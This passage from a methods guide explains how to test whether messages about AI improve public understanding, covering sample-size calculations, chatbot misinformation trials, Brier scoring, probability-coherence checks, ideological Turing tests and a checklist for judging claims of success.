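Suppose 40% of the comparison group correctly answer a question about how engineers find faults, and the charity hopes its text will raise this to 48%. A standard formula gives the number of people needed in each group:

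*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

Here *p*₁ is 0.40 and *p*₂ is 0.48. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false positive at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, meaning that it would detect a real rise of this size four times out of five. The result is

7.84 × (0.24 + 0.2496) / 0.0064 ≈ 600.

The last column shows how many people the charity would have to recruit if a quarter of them didn't return for the follow-up.

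| Rise in correct answers | People needed per group | People to recruit per group |
|---|---|---|
| 40% to 50% | about 385 | about 510 |
| 40% to 48% | about 600 | about 800 |
| 40% to 44% | about 2,400 | about 3,200 |

Halving the effect quadruples the number of people a trial needs, because the sample-size formula divides by the square of the effect. A short text may well have an effect of only a few points, and many small trials have little chance of detecting an effect that small.

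Small trials also exaggerate the effects they find. With 100 people per group, a real rise of eight points would be statistically significant only about one time in five. The measured rise would have to be about 14 points to be significant, so any significant rise would overstate the real one by at least 70%.

Asking each person several questions makes the scores more reliable, so a study needs fewer people. Comparing each person's scores before and after a lesson also reduces the number needed. Seabrooke and colleagues calculated that 147 participants would be enough to detect a gain of 0.30 standard deviations between tests before and after the game. But without a control group, researchers can't separate the effect of a lesson from the effect of practice at the test.

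Recruiting extra people makes up for those lost at follow-up, but it doesn't remove bias. If a text bores some readers and they don't come back, those who remain may make it look better than it is. The charity should report how many people each group lost and how those people had scored at first.

### Trials with chatbots

Some recent trials test whether talking to a chatbot can improve people's judgement. Jaidka and colleagues gave about 2,200 people in the US, India and Singapore real photographs, some with false captions. A chatbot took one group through five steps, such as comparing the picture with the caption and checking the source, before giving its verdict. Other groups got a written explanation, a set of links or no help.

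The chatbot produced the largest immediate gain in discernment, but it was only 0.097 standard deviations. A simple trial would need about 1,700 people per group to reliably detect a gain that small. A week later, without the chatbot, its users had no advantage and had lost ground to the control group, especially in India and Singapore. In India this happened even with claims the chatbot had never discussed, so people there had apparently not learned to use its method.

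*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) followed 67 people for a month as they judged real and AI-generated news with a chatbot's help. Their accuracy rose by 21% during the assisted sessions, but by the fourth week their unassisted accuracy on new items was 15.3% lower than at the start. The study was small and everyone in it used the chatbot, so tiredness or boredom might explain part of the fall. The researchers had also removed the six news items that the chatbot misjudged, so participants had little reason to practise doubting it.

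Other chatbot trials measure a change in belief. In an experiment from *Just the Facts* (2026), belief in a conspiracy theory fell 8 to 12 points more among people who talked to a chatbot than in a control group. A test of discernment would also measure belief in conspiracies that really happened, such as Watergate. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) describes studies that measured how far people's views moved after a chatbot tried to change them, with some people reading a warning first. A smaller change could mean that people rightly rejected the chatbot's false claims or that they ignored its accurate evidence.

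These trials were about news, politics and conspiracy theories, so they don't show whether a chatbot could teach people about where AI is heading and its risks. They are still a good reason to test people without the chatbot, on new claims, some weeks later.

### Questions without an answer key

Researchers have at least three ways to test the reasoning behind an estimate of the chance that people will lose control of AI, although nobody can check whether the estimate itself is correct.

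People can forecast events that will soon be settled, and researchers can score their forecasts. The Brier score is the average of (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect score is 0, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25. Suppose Dana and Eli forecast three events for the next six months, with these invented results:

| Event | Dana | Eli | Did it happen? |
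|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1% of Americans name technology as the country's biggest problem in a Gallup poll | 70% | 60% | Yes |
| The US Senate passes a bill on paid political posts | 20% | 30% | No |
| METR reports a longer time horizon than any in its latest chart | 90% | 50% | No |

Dana's score is (0.09 + 0.04 + 0.81) / 3 = 0.31, and Eli's is (0.16 + 0.09 + 0.25) / 3 = 0.17. Dana did better on two of the three events, but her confident mistake about the last one gave her the worse score overall. The score also rewards honesty. Someone who thinks an event is 70% likely can expect a score of 0.21 if they say so, but 0.30 if they exaggerate to 100%.

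A trial that uses forecasts needs many events as well as many people. If 1,000 participants forecast the same three events, a message that exaggerates the speed of AI progress could produce the most accurate forecasts just because AI happened to advance quickly that spring. The events should therefore include some that would favour an alarming view and some that would favour a reassuring one. Accuracy on six-month forecasts is also only weak evidence that someone is right about the next fifty years.

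Researchers can also check whether people's probabilities fit together, as in the experiments on the conjunction fallacy. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance of AGI by 2050, a 10% chance of catastrophe by then if it arrives and a 1% chance if it doesn't. Their overall estimate should be

0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 5.5%.

If they say 20%, at least one of their figures is wrong. Researchers should ask these questions at different points in the survey, so that people can't just make their answers match. But consistent estimates can still be wrong, and a person who answers 0% to everything will pass this test.

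The most demanding test, known as an ideological Turing test, is to state the case for a view you reject so well that its supporters can't tell you aren't one of them. Participants write 100 words on why someone might expect humans to lose control of AI, and another 100 on why someone might not. Researchers mix these with texts by people who hold each view, and ask other supporters of the view to pick out the genuine ones. If judges accept 80% of the genuine texts, 65% of those by people who read the message and 50% of those by the comparison group, the message probably helped.

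Participants have to argue both sides, because a one-sided message might teach them to argue for its conclusion while leaving them with only a caricature of the opposing view. They should also write under supervision, since a chatbot could otherwise do the task for them.

### A checklist for claims of success

When a campaign, company or researcher announces that a message about AI works, check the following:

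1. **What did they count as success?** Look for questions with answers that someone can check. More worry, less worry and more signatures don't show understanding.
2. **Did people judge both true and false claims?** Look for separate results for each, since discernment can stay the same while people become more credulous or more suspicious.
3. **Did the claims include alarming and reassuring ones?** Both groups should contain true and false claims of similar difficulty.
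4. **What did the comparison group read?** It should be a text of similar length. If there was no comparison group, the change may have another cause.
5. **Did chance decide who read what?** People who choose to read a message differ from those who don't.
6. **Did the researchers publish their plan first?** Check that the result they announce is the main outcome they registered.
7. **How many people were in each group?** To detect a rise from 40% to 48% on a single question, a trial needs about 600.
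8. **How many dropped out?** Be suspicious if one group lost many more people than the other.
9. **Could participants have guessed the desired answer?** The risk is greatest when a speaker or campaign questions its own audience.
10. **When was the last test?** A gain on the same day may be gone within a week.
11. **Did people have to apply the idea to something new?** If every question repeats the message, the test may only measure memory.
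12. **Has anyone else found the same result?** A repeat by researchers who expected the message to fail is worth more than another by its designers.
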